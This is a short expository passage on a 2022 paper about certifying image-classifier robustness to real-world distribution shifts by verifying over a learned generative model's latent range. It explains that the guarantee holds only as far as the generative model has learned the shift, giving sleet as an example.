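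Some changes to an image have no usable formula. For these, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generative model on examples of the shift and let a few of its internal numbers vary within a set range. They verify the classifier on every image the model can produce within that range. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the generative model has learned the shift. For example, the proof does not cover sleet if the model never learned to produce it.
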